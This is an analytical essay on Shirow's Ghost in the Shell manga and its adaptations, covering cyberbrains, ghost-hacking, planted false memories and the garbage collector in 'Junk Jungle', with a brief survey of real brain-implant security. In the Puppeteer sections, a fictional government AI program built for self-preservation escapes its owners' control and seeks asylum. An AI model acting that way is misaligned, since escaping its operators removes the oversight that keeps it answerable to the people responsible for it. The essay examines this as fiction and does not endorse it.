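# Cyberbrains, ghost-hacking and false memories in Masamune Shirow's Ghost in the Shell

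## What a cyberbrain is in Shirow's manga

*The Ghost in the Shell* is a science-fiction manga by Masamune Shirow, the pen name of the Kobe artist Masanori Oda. Kodansha serialized it in *Young Magazine Pirate Edition* from May 1989 to late 1990 and published it as a book in 1991. Frederik Schodt and Toren Smith translated the 1995 English edition, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Shirow Masamune*. The story opens in 2029, in a Japan that has rebuilt itself after further world wars, and follows Section 9, a government security unit that hunts terrorists and computer criminals. Major Motoko Kusanagi, who leads the unit in the field, has an entirely artificial body but still has the organic brain she was born with. Later films and television series reuse the names and some of the scenes but change much of the rest.

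Many people in the manga's Japan have a cyberbrain, a human brain with implants that connect it to machines, networks and other brains. In Dark Horse Comics' *Dark Horse Interview, 1995*, Shirow said that computer brains were nothing new and compared his work to cooking with familiar ingredients. He had already used brain enhancements, two-way communication and several kinds of hacking in *Appleseed*, a manga he began in 1985 that takes place about a century after *The Ghost in the Shell*.

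### From nerve cells to the network

A cyberbrain is a living brain that has been injected with micromachines, devices small enough to work alongside nerve cells. The micromachines form a network through which the brain can exchange signals directly with equipment outside the skull. Kodansha's *Cyberbrain*, a glossary entry on the franchise's official website, similarly defines it as a brain that has received micromachines and can connect directly to the net. In Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #01*, the first part of a long interview about the manga, Shirow described a micromachine network "running on the neural network" of a person's spinal column. The machinery therefore runs on top of the nerves rather than as a separate computer that the brain consults.

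A cyberbrain mostly gives its owner new ways to communicate. Members of Section 9 talk silently by sending words as data, and they can share their sight the same way, so one officer sees what another is looking at. A cyberbrain can also use storage outside the head, as a computer uses an external drive. Kodansha's list also includes automatic searching, conversation across languages, checking memories, and simulated experiences. Most of these functions require the cyberbrain to receive signals as well as send them, which also makes it possible for intruders to break in.

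Komel (2016), in *The Ghost Outside Its Shell*, describes cyberbrains that range from a minimal interface to the replacement of almost the whole brain. The extent of bodily replacement varies separately. Someone with a brain implant may otherwise keep the body they grew up with, or may replace a limb, several organs, or everything below the brain. Kusanagi is close to full bodily replacement, which is not unusual in her world. Aïn (2019), in *Fragmentation de l’être*, notes that characters in the manga commonly exchange flesh for a cybernetic body that houses the brain. Kodansha's *Prosthetic Body* mentions drawbacks: the high price, the distress that comes when body and mind no longer match, and the possibility that one artificial part will force the replacement of other organs.

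Shirow describes one network running on another, with no clear border between the biological brain and the computers for an owner to guard. The Conversation's *Ghost in the Shell thrills but ducks the philosophical questions* presents them as two brains in one head, a biological brain and powerful embedded computers, with neural implants between them. That works as a first approximation, but it suggests that the real self is safe on the biological side.

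His drawings don't settle the question either. Shirow admitted to Kodansha that he "failed a bit" in showing clearly how the brain and the micromachines relate, and he blamed his technique at the time. The interviewer politely disagreed, but the relationship is unclear in the drawings, and this matters to anyone who wants to reason from the manga about memory. Readers can see that a cyberbrain takes in data, but it is much harder to tell whether a given memory is then stored in the nerve cells, in the micromachines or in some pattern across both.

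### Why there is a cable in the neck

The best-known image of the technology is a cable plugged into the back of a character's neck. In Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #02* (2023), Shirow explained that he used cables mainly because readers in the 1980s did not grasp wireless links. He had tried wireless links in *Appleseed*, where criminals hijack police robots by radio and attack control-room operators through what they see on their screens, but those scenes "didn't get across to audiences". None of the readers he was drawing for had a mobile phone. When one character plugs a cable into another, the reader can see at once that something is passing between them.

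So the cable is partly a storytelling device. Characters in the manga also talk at a distance without a visible wire, so unplugging the cable does not guarantee that a cyberbrain is safe.

Shirow did have a technical reason for choosing the neck. He suspected that a connection to nerve clusters near the telencephalon, the large upper part of the brain, would be more efficient and make heat easier to manage. He also thought that the many folds around the cerebrum would leave little room for implants that handle power and communications. The top of the spine is close to the brain and avoids the folds. He offered this as an educated guess, but he typically liked to have a physical reason for things, even where the story only needed a picture. He had bought the science magazine *Nikkei Science* on and off since 1974, when he could afford it.

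When Shirow had no physical basis for a design, he borrowed from things he had seen. He drew cyberspace as rings of fine lines, an image he thought came from the rows of dials in Leiji Matsumoto's space manga *Galaxy Express 999* and from the round bottles of coloured paint that his father, who did lettering for a printing company, kept at home.

### Ghost and shell

Shirow calls a person's mind or self a "ghost" and the body that carries it, natural or manufactured, a "shell". Komel defines the ghost as individual consciousness and adds that, in the manga, someone who replaces their entire body still counts as human as long as the ghost remains. Komel also says that copying a ghost, which the characters call ghost-dubbing, is nearly impossible and that the copy is always worse than the original.

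Komel also treats the ghost as what separates humans from robots. But the Puppeteer, the hacker Section 9 pursues, turns out to be a government-made program, and Aïn counts it as having a ghost. If she is right, humans are not the only ones with ghosts in this manga. Kodansha's *Ghost* describes the ghost more cautiously, as something "believed to be unique to humans", but that entry covers the later television series *Stand Alone Complex* and is weak evidence about the manga. Shirow himself seems not to insist on a firm line between humans and robots. In an interview with his translator in Kobe (Schodt 1998, *Masamune Shirow*), he wondered whether a robot able to live with people as an equal would still be a robot, or "just a human made of different materials".

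Shirow came up with the English title before the Japanese one, *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, which means roughly "Mobile Armored Riot Police". Komel reports that the editor preferred the Japanese title because it was less philosophical and more action-oriented. Professor Latinx's *Ghost in the Shell* notes that the English title honours Arthur Koestler's book *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967). Koestler took his phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it to mock René Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are different kinds of thing. Koestler saw the mind as an attribute of the living body, not a separate thing inside it.

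Shirow took a phrase from Koestler and, according to Suvilay (2017) in *L'âme des machines dans The Ghost in the Shell*, also wanted to popularise Koestler's idea of the holon and extend it to computers. A holon is a whole in its own right and also part of something larger, as a cell is part of an organ and an organ is part of an animal. On that model, a person with a cyberbrain can be both an individual and a component of a network.

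Nippon.com's *Shirow Masamune and the Predictions of “Ghost in the Shell”* (2025) argues that Shirow rejects any split between mind and body and does not believe that a ghost can be taken out of the body. In this reading, brain, nerves, body, city and nature belong to a single complex network. The essay compares this view with the Buddhist teachings that no eternal soul exists apart from the rest of reality and that all phenomena depend on one another. Fujita (2023), in *What Lies Between “Ghost in the Shell” and “Ghost in the Shell 2: Innocence”*, also finds Shinto and Buddhist terms throughout the manga, and thinks Shirow was drawing attention to parallels with information theory, but declines to say whether they hold.

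The reading is persuasive as an account of Shirow's outlook but less secure for this particular book. By the essay's own account, the best examples come from *Orion*, a separate manga, and from the 2001 sequel, *Ghost in the Shell 2*. The vocabulary of the first volume also counts against the reading, since a ghost "in" a shell sounds very like Descartes. Komel makes a general version of this complaint, arguing that thinkers who try to refute Descartes by reducing the mind to the body still begin by dividing the two. In 1998, Shirow raised the theory that emotions are chemical, but said to Schodt that people's sense that there must be more than chemicals at work "may indicate that there are other factors".

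Still, the plot fits the reading better than the vocabulary does. Kusanagi has given up nearly all her flesh but kept her brain. Komel calls the Puppeteer a "ghost without a shell", yet a program also needs hardware to run on. If Shirow does mean that mind and brain are one system, then a cyberbrain holds no inner soul beyond an intruder's reach, and changing the brain changes the person.

### The notes beside the panels

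Readers know much of this from the notes Shirow puts in the white space around his panels. Fandom's *Ghost in the Shell (manga)* estimates that the notes and commentary take up more than 30 pages of the complete English edition. Nikkei Asia's *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator* describes notes on physical space and the soul, on characters' intentions, and on his sources.

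Some of Shirow's notes explain the equipment, such as how a future hacker might copy information from a cyberbrain without detection, or how often the unit's spider-like robots need fresh fluid for their neurochips. Some cover daily life, including the pills or paste that early cyborgs would have had to eat. Others are opinions. Shirow gives his views on the death penalty, and he describes cyborgs who channel spirits and suggests a link with the voices that some people with schizophrenia hear. The notes on equipment are good evidence for the rules of the fictional world. The notes on spirits are evidence of what interested Shirow, not findings about the brain.

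Real and invented science also mix freely in the book. Schodt once spent days in a library looking for a scientific term, only to learn that Shirow had made it up. (Shirow laughed.)

At least one of Shirow's notes makes the story less certain. Late in the manga, Kusanagi sees the Puppeteer as an angel, and Shirow comments that she may only have imagined it, although as the author he could have said what was really there. *Functions of author’s commentaries in the manga “Ghost in the Shell” (2025)* describes such comments as part of a pattern in which Shirow shifts from being the all-powerful creator of his world to being its chronicler.

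Suvilay observes that the notes keep interrupting the story, and that most readers treated them as marginal and followed the police investigations instead. The animator Kazuchika Kise, who had already worked on a film of an earlier Shirow manga, told Kodansha that he bought the book as soon as it came out and "didn't fully get it". Shirow told Schodt that he did not set out to explain the characters' world at length, because it is obvious to them, and that he hoped it would come to feel natural to readers as well. The detective Togusa is in the cast partly to provide explanations, because the other detectives are veterans who would never stop to give them.

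### What Shirow was aiming at

In Kodansha's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #03* (2023), Shirow described his theme as "the senses of wonder and universality encompassed within probability and logic". He contrasted this with the universal appeal of tragedy and emotion, which he called the more popular choice, and said he had pursued no emotional payoffs and no lessons in a literary sense. By this account, the manga is not a warning about brain implants, though its cyberbrain technology makes it easy to read as one.

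Shirow modelled the framework of his fictional universe on the Game of Life, a mathematical game from 1970. It consists of a grid of cells, each of which lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The player sets the first pattern and makes no further moves. Shirow said that his theme was, if anything, what will become of humanity, as worked out through such a game.

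He was speaking more than thirty years after the fact, and authors sometimes revise their account of what they intended. But he had said something similar in 1998, when he told Schodt that technology is a problem only in the way people use it. He sounded no more alarmed in 2025, when he told Nikkei Asia that the merging of Kusanagi and the Puppeteer can be seen as the same thing as people using smartphones all the time. The manga still has victims, including a garbage collector with false memories of a marriage. By Shirow's account, he included them to show what could happen to people once brains accept data from outside, not to argue against building cyberbrains.

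## How ghost-hacking works and who is made a puppet

Ghost-hacking means breaking into a person's cyberbrain to read, alter or control their mind. The hacker first needs a connection, which can be a cable, a radio link or a call that the victim agrees to take. In Shirow's manga, the hacker can then copy information without the victim noticing, falsify what the victim sees or hears, move the victim's body, or rewrite what the victim remembers and wants. To rewrite a memory, the hacker plants a simulated experience, a false memory or dream that the victim believes really happened.

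Penguin Random House, in its description of the English edition, says that ghost hackers reprogram people into puppets who carry out the hackers' crimes. Some puppets may not know they are being controlled, while others know that someone else is moving their arm.

Shirow says little about how a hacker breaks into a cyberbrain and much more about what the hacker can do once inside. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, Kusanagi and her technical staff get past encryption mainly because they are so skilled.

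### Reading a mind and feeding it sensations

The hardest intrusion to detect is theft by copying, which Shirow describes in one of his notes. The owner still has everything the hacker took, so nothing is missing.

The best example of one mind reading another is Kusanagi's "dive" into the Puppeteer in the ninth chapter, "Bye Bye Clay". Diving means entering another mind through one's own cyberbrain. The Puppeteer is dying when she enters, and it notices her. She later finds it in her own mind, so reading someone else's ghost is less one-sided than copying a file.

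False sensations are harder to link to a single scene. Nippon.com's *Shirow Masamune and the Predictions of “Ghost in the Shell”* says in general terms that the manga foresaw the hacking of people's perception. The clearest example is a comic accident in the third chapter, "Junk Jungle". Section 9's chief, Daisuke Aramaki, orders Kusanagi's colleague Batou to call her back from leave. Batou links to her cyberbrain while she is sharing an erotic simulation with women friends. He receives sensations for which his male body has no nerve endings, and they make him ill.

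Nobody is attacking Batou, but the scene establishes that a cyberbrain can deliver a sensation that the owner's body could not have produced. A hacker who wanted to falsify sight or hearing would need exactly that. (Many English readers have seen only part of the scene. Fanbase Press explains that Shirow himself decided to remove the explicit pages, that Dark Horse published an uncensored volume in 2004, and that Kodansha went back to the cut version in 2009.)

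The attack on the control-room operators in *Appleseed* is a more hostile version. Shirow told Kodansha that the earlier manga included both "digital and analog hacking methods", and an attack through a screen is presumably analog. It needs no plug, because the signal enters through the victim's eyes. If the same method works in the world of *The Ghost in the Shell*, even someone who refuses every cable connection is vulnerable.

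### Moving someone else's body

Togusa, a former policeman, is one of the least modified members of Section 9. Fanbase Press notes that he turns down combat enhancements. In "Junk Jungle" he is about to shoot a suspect in the head to protect Kusanagi when she takes over his body and stops him. His mostly natural body gives him no protection, because she needs only the link to his brain.

Nicola Kapron, in *Ghost in the Shell: The Horror of Mass Production*, compares Kusanagi's control of Togusa with the chapter's main crime, in which a hacker uses a garbage collector, and thinks the parallel calls the meaning of autonomy into question. The cases are similar, but the two men are in different positions. Kusanagi changes what Togusa does but not what he wants. He presumably still means to fire, and he can be angry about it afterwards. If she had altered his wishes, he would have lowered the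 gun himself and thought it was his own decision.

She also has a decent reason, as the suspect would otherwise be dead. Her other uses of the power are harder to defend. At the end of the second chapter, "Super Spartan", the Home Affairs Minister hints over a video call that he will make trouble for Section 9 unless she follows a political line. She asks to link with him directly, and when he agrees, she makes him punch himself in the face. She does the same to Batou when he complains about the sensations he has picked up from her, and the blow cracks one of his artificial eyes.

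Shirow draws both punches as jokes and presents the hack as a good comeback, though a police officer has seized control of a government minister's arm during a political argument. TV Tropes points out that Section 9 regularly breaks laws that bind other agencies and has almost no oversight. In the eighth chapter, "Dumb Barter", Aramaki says that the unit is interested in results, "not ideals".

Control of a body doesn't even require a living person. The evidence is in *Ghost in the Shell 1.5: Human-Error Processor*, a collection of stories that Shirow published in magazines between 1991 and 1996. In the first, "Fat Cat", a young woman asks Section 9 to look into her father's strange behaviour. Fandom says that someone is operating him by remote control through his electronic brain. Dark Horse's *Ghost in the Shell 1.5* names a dead businessman, Hayasaka, who keeps turning up "walking and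 talking", and presents the puppeting as something the agents have yet to establish. Shannon Oxley (2021), in an encyclopedia entry on the manga, states outright that a hacker controls the corpse. (Oxley makes Hayasaka a politician, and the entry mixes in characters from the television series, so it is the weaker guide to details.)

In the next story, "Drive Slave", Section 9 has to protect a witness in a trial over defective micromachines. According to Dark Horse, the assassins are heavily armed corpses under remote control.

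These dead puppets show how little an observer can learn from behaviour. Hayasaka moves and holds conversations without a ghost of his own. His daughter suspects something because, unlike a stranger, she knows how he normally behaves. Kusanagi exploits this difficulty when she faces a manslaughter charge in the first volume. She sends out a body she operates remotely, lets someone shoot it in the head, and escapes because everyone believes she has died.

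### Barriers, traces and disconnection

A cyberbrain's owner can try to keep intruders out, hurt them, find them or cut the connection. The first defence is a barrier, a layer of security around the brain or the ghost. *The Ghost in the Shell* (2026), With Eyes East's review of the seventh episode of the 2026 television series, mentions two types. Section 9's operators detect what may be a "ghost barrier" in the artificial body the hacker has occupied, so they think there could be a ghost inside. The hacker has entered that body to resist an "attack barrier" belonging to a rival agency, Section 6. These details come from the television version, though the episode adapts "Bye Bye Clay".

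In the manga, Section 9 sometimes runs into security that counter-attacks. TV Tropes describes encryption that can scramble the brain of the person trying to break it. Such counter-attacks are possible because a link carries signals both ways. Batou opens the connection to Kusanagi, and she uses it to make him punch himself in the face.

Diving is therefore dangerous even for an expert. In the 2026 series, Kusanagi gives the dying hacker access to her speech functions so it can talk with her voice, then begins to lose herself. Batou warns her that if she goes too deep, her memories will fuse with the network. With Eyes East describes the technical talk in this scene as nearly impenetrable and says much of it rests on a 1989 understanding of computers built largely from metaphor. It would be unwise to draw exact rules from this dialogue.

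Tracing works from the victim back to the attacker. In "Junk Jungle", Section 9 has two hours to follow a virus from the cyberbrain of the Foreign Minister's interpreter to its source. The team succeeds, but a trace identifies only the place a signal comes from. If the person there is also a puppet, the police have found another victim and may not realise it. A hacker therefore has good reason to work through a puppet, because the puppet's brain takes any counter-attack and the police arrest the puppet instead of the hacker.

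Disconnection would stop a remote intruder more reliably than any barrier, but the owner would lose most of what a cyberbrain is for, including silent speech, shared sight and storage outside the head. Section 9 could hardly work that way. Its members keep their brains open to one another, which lets them fight as a team but also lets Kusanagi override Togusa in a fraction of a second. Disconnection also comes too late for anyone whose memories an intruder has already changed.

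Full cyborgs in Section 9, such as Kusanagi, also depend on the government for their bodies, and a barrier against hackers does not protect them from that. Kapron points out that the government owns these bodies, that they need constant maintenance, and that an officer who resigns has to give hers back.

### The Puppeteer

The Puppeteer, called the "Puppet Master" in the English version of the 1995 film, breaks into people's cyberbrains and edits their memories or takes over their bodies so that they commit its crimes for it. Characters in the manga describe it as "one of the most extraordinary hackers in the history of cyber-brain crime", and at first they assume it is human.

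Fandom's summary of the manga identifies the program behind these crimes as Project 2501, a secret project of the Foreign Ministry's Treaty Bureau, also known as Section 6. According to Kapron, the ministry designed it to hack specific targets and guide their actions. The program was therefore built to commit crimes like these, and Section 9 spends much of the book pursuing a program that belongs to another government department.

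The 2026 series changes the program's origin. With Eyes East reports that in this version a company called Neutron created it in a laboratory in the MAG Union, a foreign state, for Section 6 to use in an affair involving platinum mining. Section 6 is behind the program's use in both versions, but in the manga the Japanese government created it.

The program escapes its owners and enters an artificial body. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this the attempted defection of an AI weapon. In the 2026 series, the program asks for political asylum as a living being. It denies being an AI, and in "Bye Bye Clay" it describes itself as "a life-form spontaneously created from the sea of information".

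Government officials answer that it is merely "a program designed for self-preservation". Such a program would ask for protection whether or not it was alive, so the request proves little. But the same argument applies to people, who also have a built-in drive to survive and ask for protection when threatened. In the 2026 version, the program replies that modern science cannot define life, which is a fair point but doesn't establish that the program is alive.

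It eventually wants to merge with Kusanagi, partly because it distrusts copying. According to Fanbase Press, it reasons that if it made exact copies of itself, a single virus could destroy them all.

### Copied children in "Robot Rondo"

In the sixth chapter, "Robot Rondo", robots built as sexual companions begin to attack people. Section 9 first suspects that the robots have become self-aware and are rejecting their work. Batou and Togusa go to the manufacturer and find an illegal ghost-dubbing system. Criminals have been smuggling children into the country, and the company has been using the system to copy the children's ghosts into its robots. According to Kapron, the company does this because copying a human brain in this world is a lot easier than creating a convincing but limited AI.

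A ghost-hacker needs the victim alive and working, or at least needs the body. Ghost-dubbing, by contrast, gives the manufacturer a new robot, while the original child suffers severe brain damage and dies. According to TV Tropes, the copy is always more limited or less sane than the original. Apparently a poor copy is good enough for a manufacturer whose customers only want a lifelike doll.

The robots' attacks turn out to be a call for help. Two of the captive girls bribe one of their captors to help them put a virus into the prototypes, which then attack the important clients who received them. Two people die and twelve are injured before Batou and Togusa rescue the girls. Batou loses his temper and tells them to accept responsibility. They reply that it isn't fair, because "the people here did bad things to us" first.

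So the girls commit crimes by proxy, much as the Puppeteer does, using bodies that carry the copied minds of other children. Batou is right that people died because of what the girls did. But the girls were prisoners awaiting the same fate as those children, and it is hard to name a safer way they could have attracted anyone's attention.

TV Tropes gives the legal penalty for dubbing as "death or mindwipe" in one place and as life imprisonment or a brain wipe in another. In both versions, a court can lawfully punish someone by erasing their mind, which is very close to the worst thing a ghost-hacker does.

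### Who makes the tools

Kapron observes that most chapters begin with terrorists, hostile countries or large companies using military hardware and software that they stole, bought second-hand or hold legitimately. The hackers in "Junk Jungle" supply their fall guy with former military equipment. The Puppeteer is a government tool that escaped control. In "Super Spartan", the state runs a home for war orphans that is also a forced-labour camp and a brainwashing facility, and human rights groups keep quiet because the water filters the children make are so useful.

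Shirow said that technology is "only a problem in the way it's used by people" in a 1998 interview with Schodt, who had asked whether an anti-technology movement might arise in Japan. Shirow thought it very unlikely, since people there worried more about schools, the law and social welfare. He expected the average person to accept micromachines without difficulty, and thought the real problem would be a "ridiculously slow" legal system. He allowed that matters are more complicated when a technology directly affects the body, as when micromachines are injected. He also worried about the growing gap between rich and poor.

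As an account of blame, the stories mostly bear him out. Somebody chose to hack the interpreter, and somebody chose to put children through the dubbing machine. The override that could make Togusa a murderer also stops him from killing a man. Kusanagi reasons in the same way in the tenth chapter, "Brain Drain", after she has killed an enemy agent whose mind someone had programmed. She holds that the programmers "really killed him" and that she was "just an unwitting accomplice". (This is convenient for her, as she was the one who killed him.)

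The remark is less convincing as an account of danger. A ghost-dubbing machine that kills the person it copies has no harmless use, at least on living people. Anyone who finds surplus military software can still use it long after the people who commissioned it have moved on. The Puppeteer is the hardest case for Shirow's view, because it makes little sense to ask whether people are using a tool well once it has aims of its own. One can still blame the ministry, but for building the Puppeteer rather than for misusing it.

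Shirow could reply that making a thing is also something people do. That would defend the remark, but it would then be true of any technology. His complaint about slow laws is more useful. In the manga, the government owns its officers' bodies and its police can seize a colleague's arm at will, and the law still seems to address very little of this.

### The security of real brain implants

Real implants reach far less of the brain than Shirow's micromachines do. Deep brain stimulators, used mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, send electrical pulses to a small region through a few electrodes. Newer brain–computer interfaces, most of them still in trials, record from a patch of the brain's surface so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or produce speech through a computer. Tamara Denning, Yoky Matsuoka and Tadayoshi Kohno wrote about "neurosecurity", the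 protection of such devices from attack, as early as 2009. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues used the word "brainjacking" for unauthorised control of an implant. In 2025 Tyler Schroder and colleagues judged that the newer interfaces were at greater risk from remote attack over a network than from physical tampering. They recommended encryption, strict checks on who can change the software, updates that need no surgery, and as few network connections as possible.

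An intruder who got into such a device might read the signals it records, which could reveal the movements or words the owner is attempting. With a stimulator, the intruder might switch off the treatment, drain the battery or change the pulses, and so cause pain, impair movement or disturb mood and self-control. That would be a serious assault on a patient, but it would still fall far short of ghost-hacking, because changing the activity of a brain region is much cruder than writing a chosen thought into it. No existing implant can give its owner a detailed memory of a wedding that never took place, or make them walk across a room and fire a gun against their will.

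## The garbage collector's false marriage

In "Junk Jungle", the third chapter of Shirow's manga, a garbage collector remembers a marriage that never happened. The chapter starts far away from him, with the Foreign Minister's interpreter. Someone has infected her cyberbrain with a virus just before a secret meeting, and Section 9 has two hours to find the source without causing an international incident. (For the English edition, Dark Horse's *Ghost in the Shell #2 (of 8)* (1995) advertised the victim as an ex-girlfriend of Togusa's, presumably the interpreter.)

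The signal comes from a garbage truck. According to Kapron, the driver has agreed to do some hacking in exchange for help finding out why his wife has suddenly demanded a divorce. Section 9 then discovers that somebody has hacked him too. Agents from a war-torn country have written a simulated experience into his cyberbrain, given him a false identity and some former military equipment, and set him up to take the blame. He has never had a wife.

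### Why he does it willingly

The plan uses one hacked mind to attack another. The interpreter is valuable because she will be in the room with the delegates, and in the 1995 film Aramaki suspects that the hacker means to use her to assassinate them. The garbage collector is useful because nobody pays attention to him. In the film, Section 9 is already watching everyone who will attend the talks, so it learns of the attack on the interpreter within 23 minutes, while the virus is still working through her barrier. The hacker had finished hacking the garbage collector before anyone knew there was a case.

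In the manga, the garbage man doesn't seem to know whose brain he is attacking. Anime News Network (2017) describes him as "unwittingly hacking" the interpreter, which fits Kapron's account if the garbage man knows that he is hacking but not whom. In the film's English dialogue, which Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)* transcribes, he instead believes he is breaking into his own wife's mind.

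A hacker could instead have controlled the garbage collector's body directly, as Kusanagi does to Togusa in the same chapter. That works instantly, but she has to hold the link and choose the movement herself. A hacker doing this to the garbage collector would have to do his round and chat with his workmate, over a connection that the police could follow. A false grievance needs no such supervision, because once he believes in the divorce, he wants what the hackers want and uses his own knowledge of the job.

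In the film, a friendly stranger in a bar overhears the garbage collector's troubles, gives him a device for breaking barriers and teaches him to make his calls from different telephones along his route. The source of the signal moves every seven minutes, so Section 9 keeps arriving at telephones he has already left. When his depot rings to say that the police have been asking about the truck, he drops the rest of his round to warn the stranger. He is grateful to the man, and nobody appears to have ordered him to give the warning.

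The divorce story also makes the crime look smaller to the garbage collector. He might well refuse to attack the Foreign Ministry, but he believes he is only prying into his wife's reasons for the divorce. This is private and slightly shameful, so he has a motive to keep quiet, although in the film he tells his workmate everything. If the police question him, he may mislead them without lying, because he believes the story himself.

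His willingness makes him a little less innocent than summaries of the story suggest. In the film, at least, he knowingly decides to break into a woman's mind because she won't explain herself, though he is mistaken about who she is. In his defence, the hacker who implanted his memory of the marriage might also have implanted his jealousy, and neither he nor Section 9 could easily tell what else the hacker had changed.

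The garbage collector can't serve as a scapegoat for long. Anyone who examines his memories will find that they are false, which clears him, and his home and records contradict his story. But he only has to hold up for a couple of hours. By then, investigators have followed the trail to him and have no further lead, because he can't tell them who sent him.

### What happens to him afterwards

In the manga, Section 9 brings no charges against the garbage collector. Kapron points out that it doesn't help the man either, and that he never appears again. The technology of 2029 cannot erase the simulated experience, so he still remembers the marriage.

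This limit exists even though the courts in Shirow's world can apparently wipe a criminal's whole mind as a punishment. Removing one thing is much harder than destroying everything. A man who remembers a marriage also remembers worrying about it at work, and the worrying really happened. A technician would have to decide which of those memories to remove.

Kapron argues that the garbage collector is "very much the government's responsibility", because the technology that damaged him was made for military purposes and nobody decommissioned it properly. The foreign agents who used it on him are surely more to blame, but a state that lets such equipment circulate owes something to the people the equipment injures. Even though he can't be cured, the state should give him money or medical care, or at least send somebody to check on him.

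Aramaki comes closest to acknowledging this when he says that in this case the fate of a nation and the life of one person "have both been treated as though they're worthless". The remark is striking from the head of a security unit, because he puts a garbage collector on the same scale as a country. He presumably means the hackers, but the remark also fits his own unit, Section 9, which then sends the man away with nothing.

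### The daughter and the photograph

Summaries of *Ghost in the Shell* often merge the manga with the film directed by Mamoru Oshii, especially in the garbage collector's story. The little girl and the photograph that many people remember are in the film. Kapron's account of the manga mentions a wife and a divorce, but no child or photograph.

The 2026 television series makes the daughter's origin harder to settle. Tokyo Weekender mentions a "beloved daughter" when discussing the series, which Science SARU made as a close adaptation of the manga. Egan (2026), who has read the manga many times, calls the series a "strict adaptation of the original text" in *The Ghost in the Shell is still haunted by the past*. The daughter may therefore come from Shirow, or the studio may have taken her from the film, which most of the series' viewers would know. The photograph is easier to place because it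 belongs to Oshii's interrogation scene and depends on it. Until someone can point to a manga panel that establishes the daughter, it is safest to credit Shirow with the wife and Oshii with the photograph, and to leave the daughter's origin open.

Kapron attributes a false identity to the manga's garbage collector. In the film, the most elaborate false identity belongs to a second puppet, a gunman whom Kusanagi catches after a chase. He believes he is Tsuan Gen Fang, aged 28, and that a military attaché at the Gavel Republic's embassy hired him a week ago for $100,000 to attack the secret meeting. The police know him as Corgi, a violent dealer in dubious goods with no link to Gavel. Unlike the garbage collector, who has gained a false past, the gunman has lost his real one, and Kusanagi asks him whether he can remember his mother's name or what she looked like.

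### Three versions of the bad news

Shirow deals with the revelation quickly. The garbage collector is "barely there" in the manga, in Tokyo Weekender's words, and he shares the chapter with car chases, diplomacy and Kusanagi's virtual holiday with her girlfriends.

Oshii slows the scene down and sets it in an interrogation room. Togusa tells the man that his memories of his wife and daughter are like a dream. The man says that can't be right. Ishikawa, another Section 9 officer, has been to his home and found a bachelor's flat. The man says he rented it when he and his wife separated, but Ishikawa replies that the records show him living there for more than ten years. The photograph comes out only after this exchange.

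The garbage collector had shown the picture to his workmate in the truck and called the girl his angel, but the workmate waved it away. Now Togusa and Ishikawa ask him who is in it. No one says in the dialogue, but the audience can see the print, and *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime* describes it as a picture of the man with a dog. He insists that the girl was there, smiling. When they ask for her name and age, and where he met his wife, he has no answers. The hacker seems to have given him the feeling of having a family but very few facts about it.

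The garbage collector asks whether he will get his old memory back. Ishikawa apologizes and tells him that it will never return in full and that traces of the simulation may remain. The Singapore Film Society's *Ghost in the Shell: adapting Japan for Hollywood* calls the scene "particularly poignant".

Oshii's film uses the garbage collector's loss partly to give Kusanagi something to worry about. During the interrogation she looks at her reflection, and Batou says that dreams and simulated experiences are all just information. The film then leaves the man and follows Kusanagi on a dive into the sea. According to scrmbl, Oshii had even less time and money than he expected and chose to focus on Kusanagi's identity as a human and a cyborg.

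The 2026 series tells "Junk Jungle" across its second and third episodes, both from July. The garbage collector again gets his equipment from a man he meets while drinking. Silverman (2026), in *The Summer 2026 Anime Preview Guide*, enjoyed how ordinary this was and noted dryly that nobody should accept "shady tech" from a stranger to keep tabs on a wife. When the garbage collector learns that the false memories cannot be removed, he seems more annoyed than anything, according to Tokyo Weekender, which contrasts this with the film's "catatonic sadness". With Eyes East describes the family life in his false memories as "loveless" and says this makes the revelation a punchline halfway through the third episode, whereas in the film it was a "gut punch".

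The series also adds to the scheme around the garbage collector. In Prime Video's episode summaries, Aramaki suspects Colonel Malles, a foreign officer living in exile in Japan, of trying to disrupt the secret meeting and of ordering the Puppeteer to release the virus. Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 8* (2026) reports that a later episode shows that the Puppeteer's real task was to attack the Gavel Republic's envoy and pin the blame on Malles. The colonel is therefore a scapegoat too, but he was chosen for who he is, whereas the garbage collector could have been anyone with a cyberbrain and a regular route.

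### Comic relief or tragedy

Tokyo Weekender calls the manga's garbage collector "little more than a comic relief". With Eyes East goes further, saying that the manga's speculation about people and technology "doesn't seem to care about people at all" and that its startling problems end in jokes and blood. Both writers know the earlier versions well, and the rest of the chapter partly supports them. Its best-known scene is the sexual simulation, which another Tokyo Weekender article defends as useful worldbuilding, but the scene hardly prepares a reader to mourn.

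With Eyes East notes that in the 2026 series Kusanagi fires miniguns during a pursuit and lets a civilian die, and concludes that victims "hardly rate". In Asian Spaces (2026) is generally positive about the series' mixture of comedy and intense emotion, but expresses pity for a dead body lying in plain view in the street while Kusanagi laughs off being shot.

The series offers some evidence of the manga's tone, but it is a weaker guide to this character. In *‘The Ghost in the Shell’ Director, Character Designer on Keeping Motoko True*, Colbert (2026) asked the director, who goes by Mokochan, why the studio had turned away from Oshii's austere style. Mokochan answered that they had not set out to change Oshii's tone, because they were working from the original manga. According to Tokyo Weekender, though, the series gives this character much more time than Shirow did, so his annoyance may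 be partly the studio's invention.

Kapron calls the garbage collector "easily one of the manga's most tragic characters". He believes he has lost his wife to a divorce, then learns that she never existed. The people who hurt him had no interest in him, and he is of no further use to those who found him. Kapron sees the character's disappearance after a single chapter as part of the injury, in a book full of people whom the state and industry treat as equipment.

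This seems right about his situation, and the light tone doesn't count against it. Shirow has said that he pursued no emotional payoffs, so he would have drawn the scene without tears whatever he thought of the victim. Aramaki's remark also shows that Shirow recognises what has happened to the man. It is fairer to complain that Shirow gives the injury too little attention. He states it in one good line and goes back to the machinery, without showing how the man coped afterwards.

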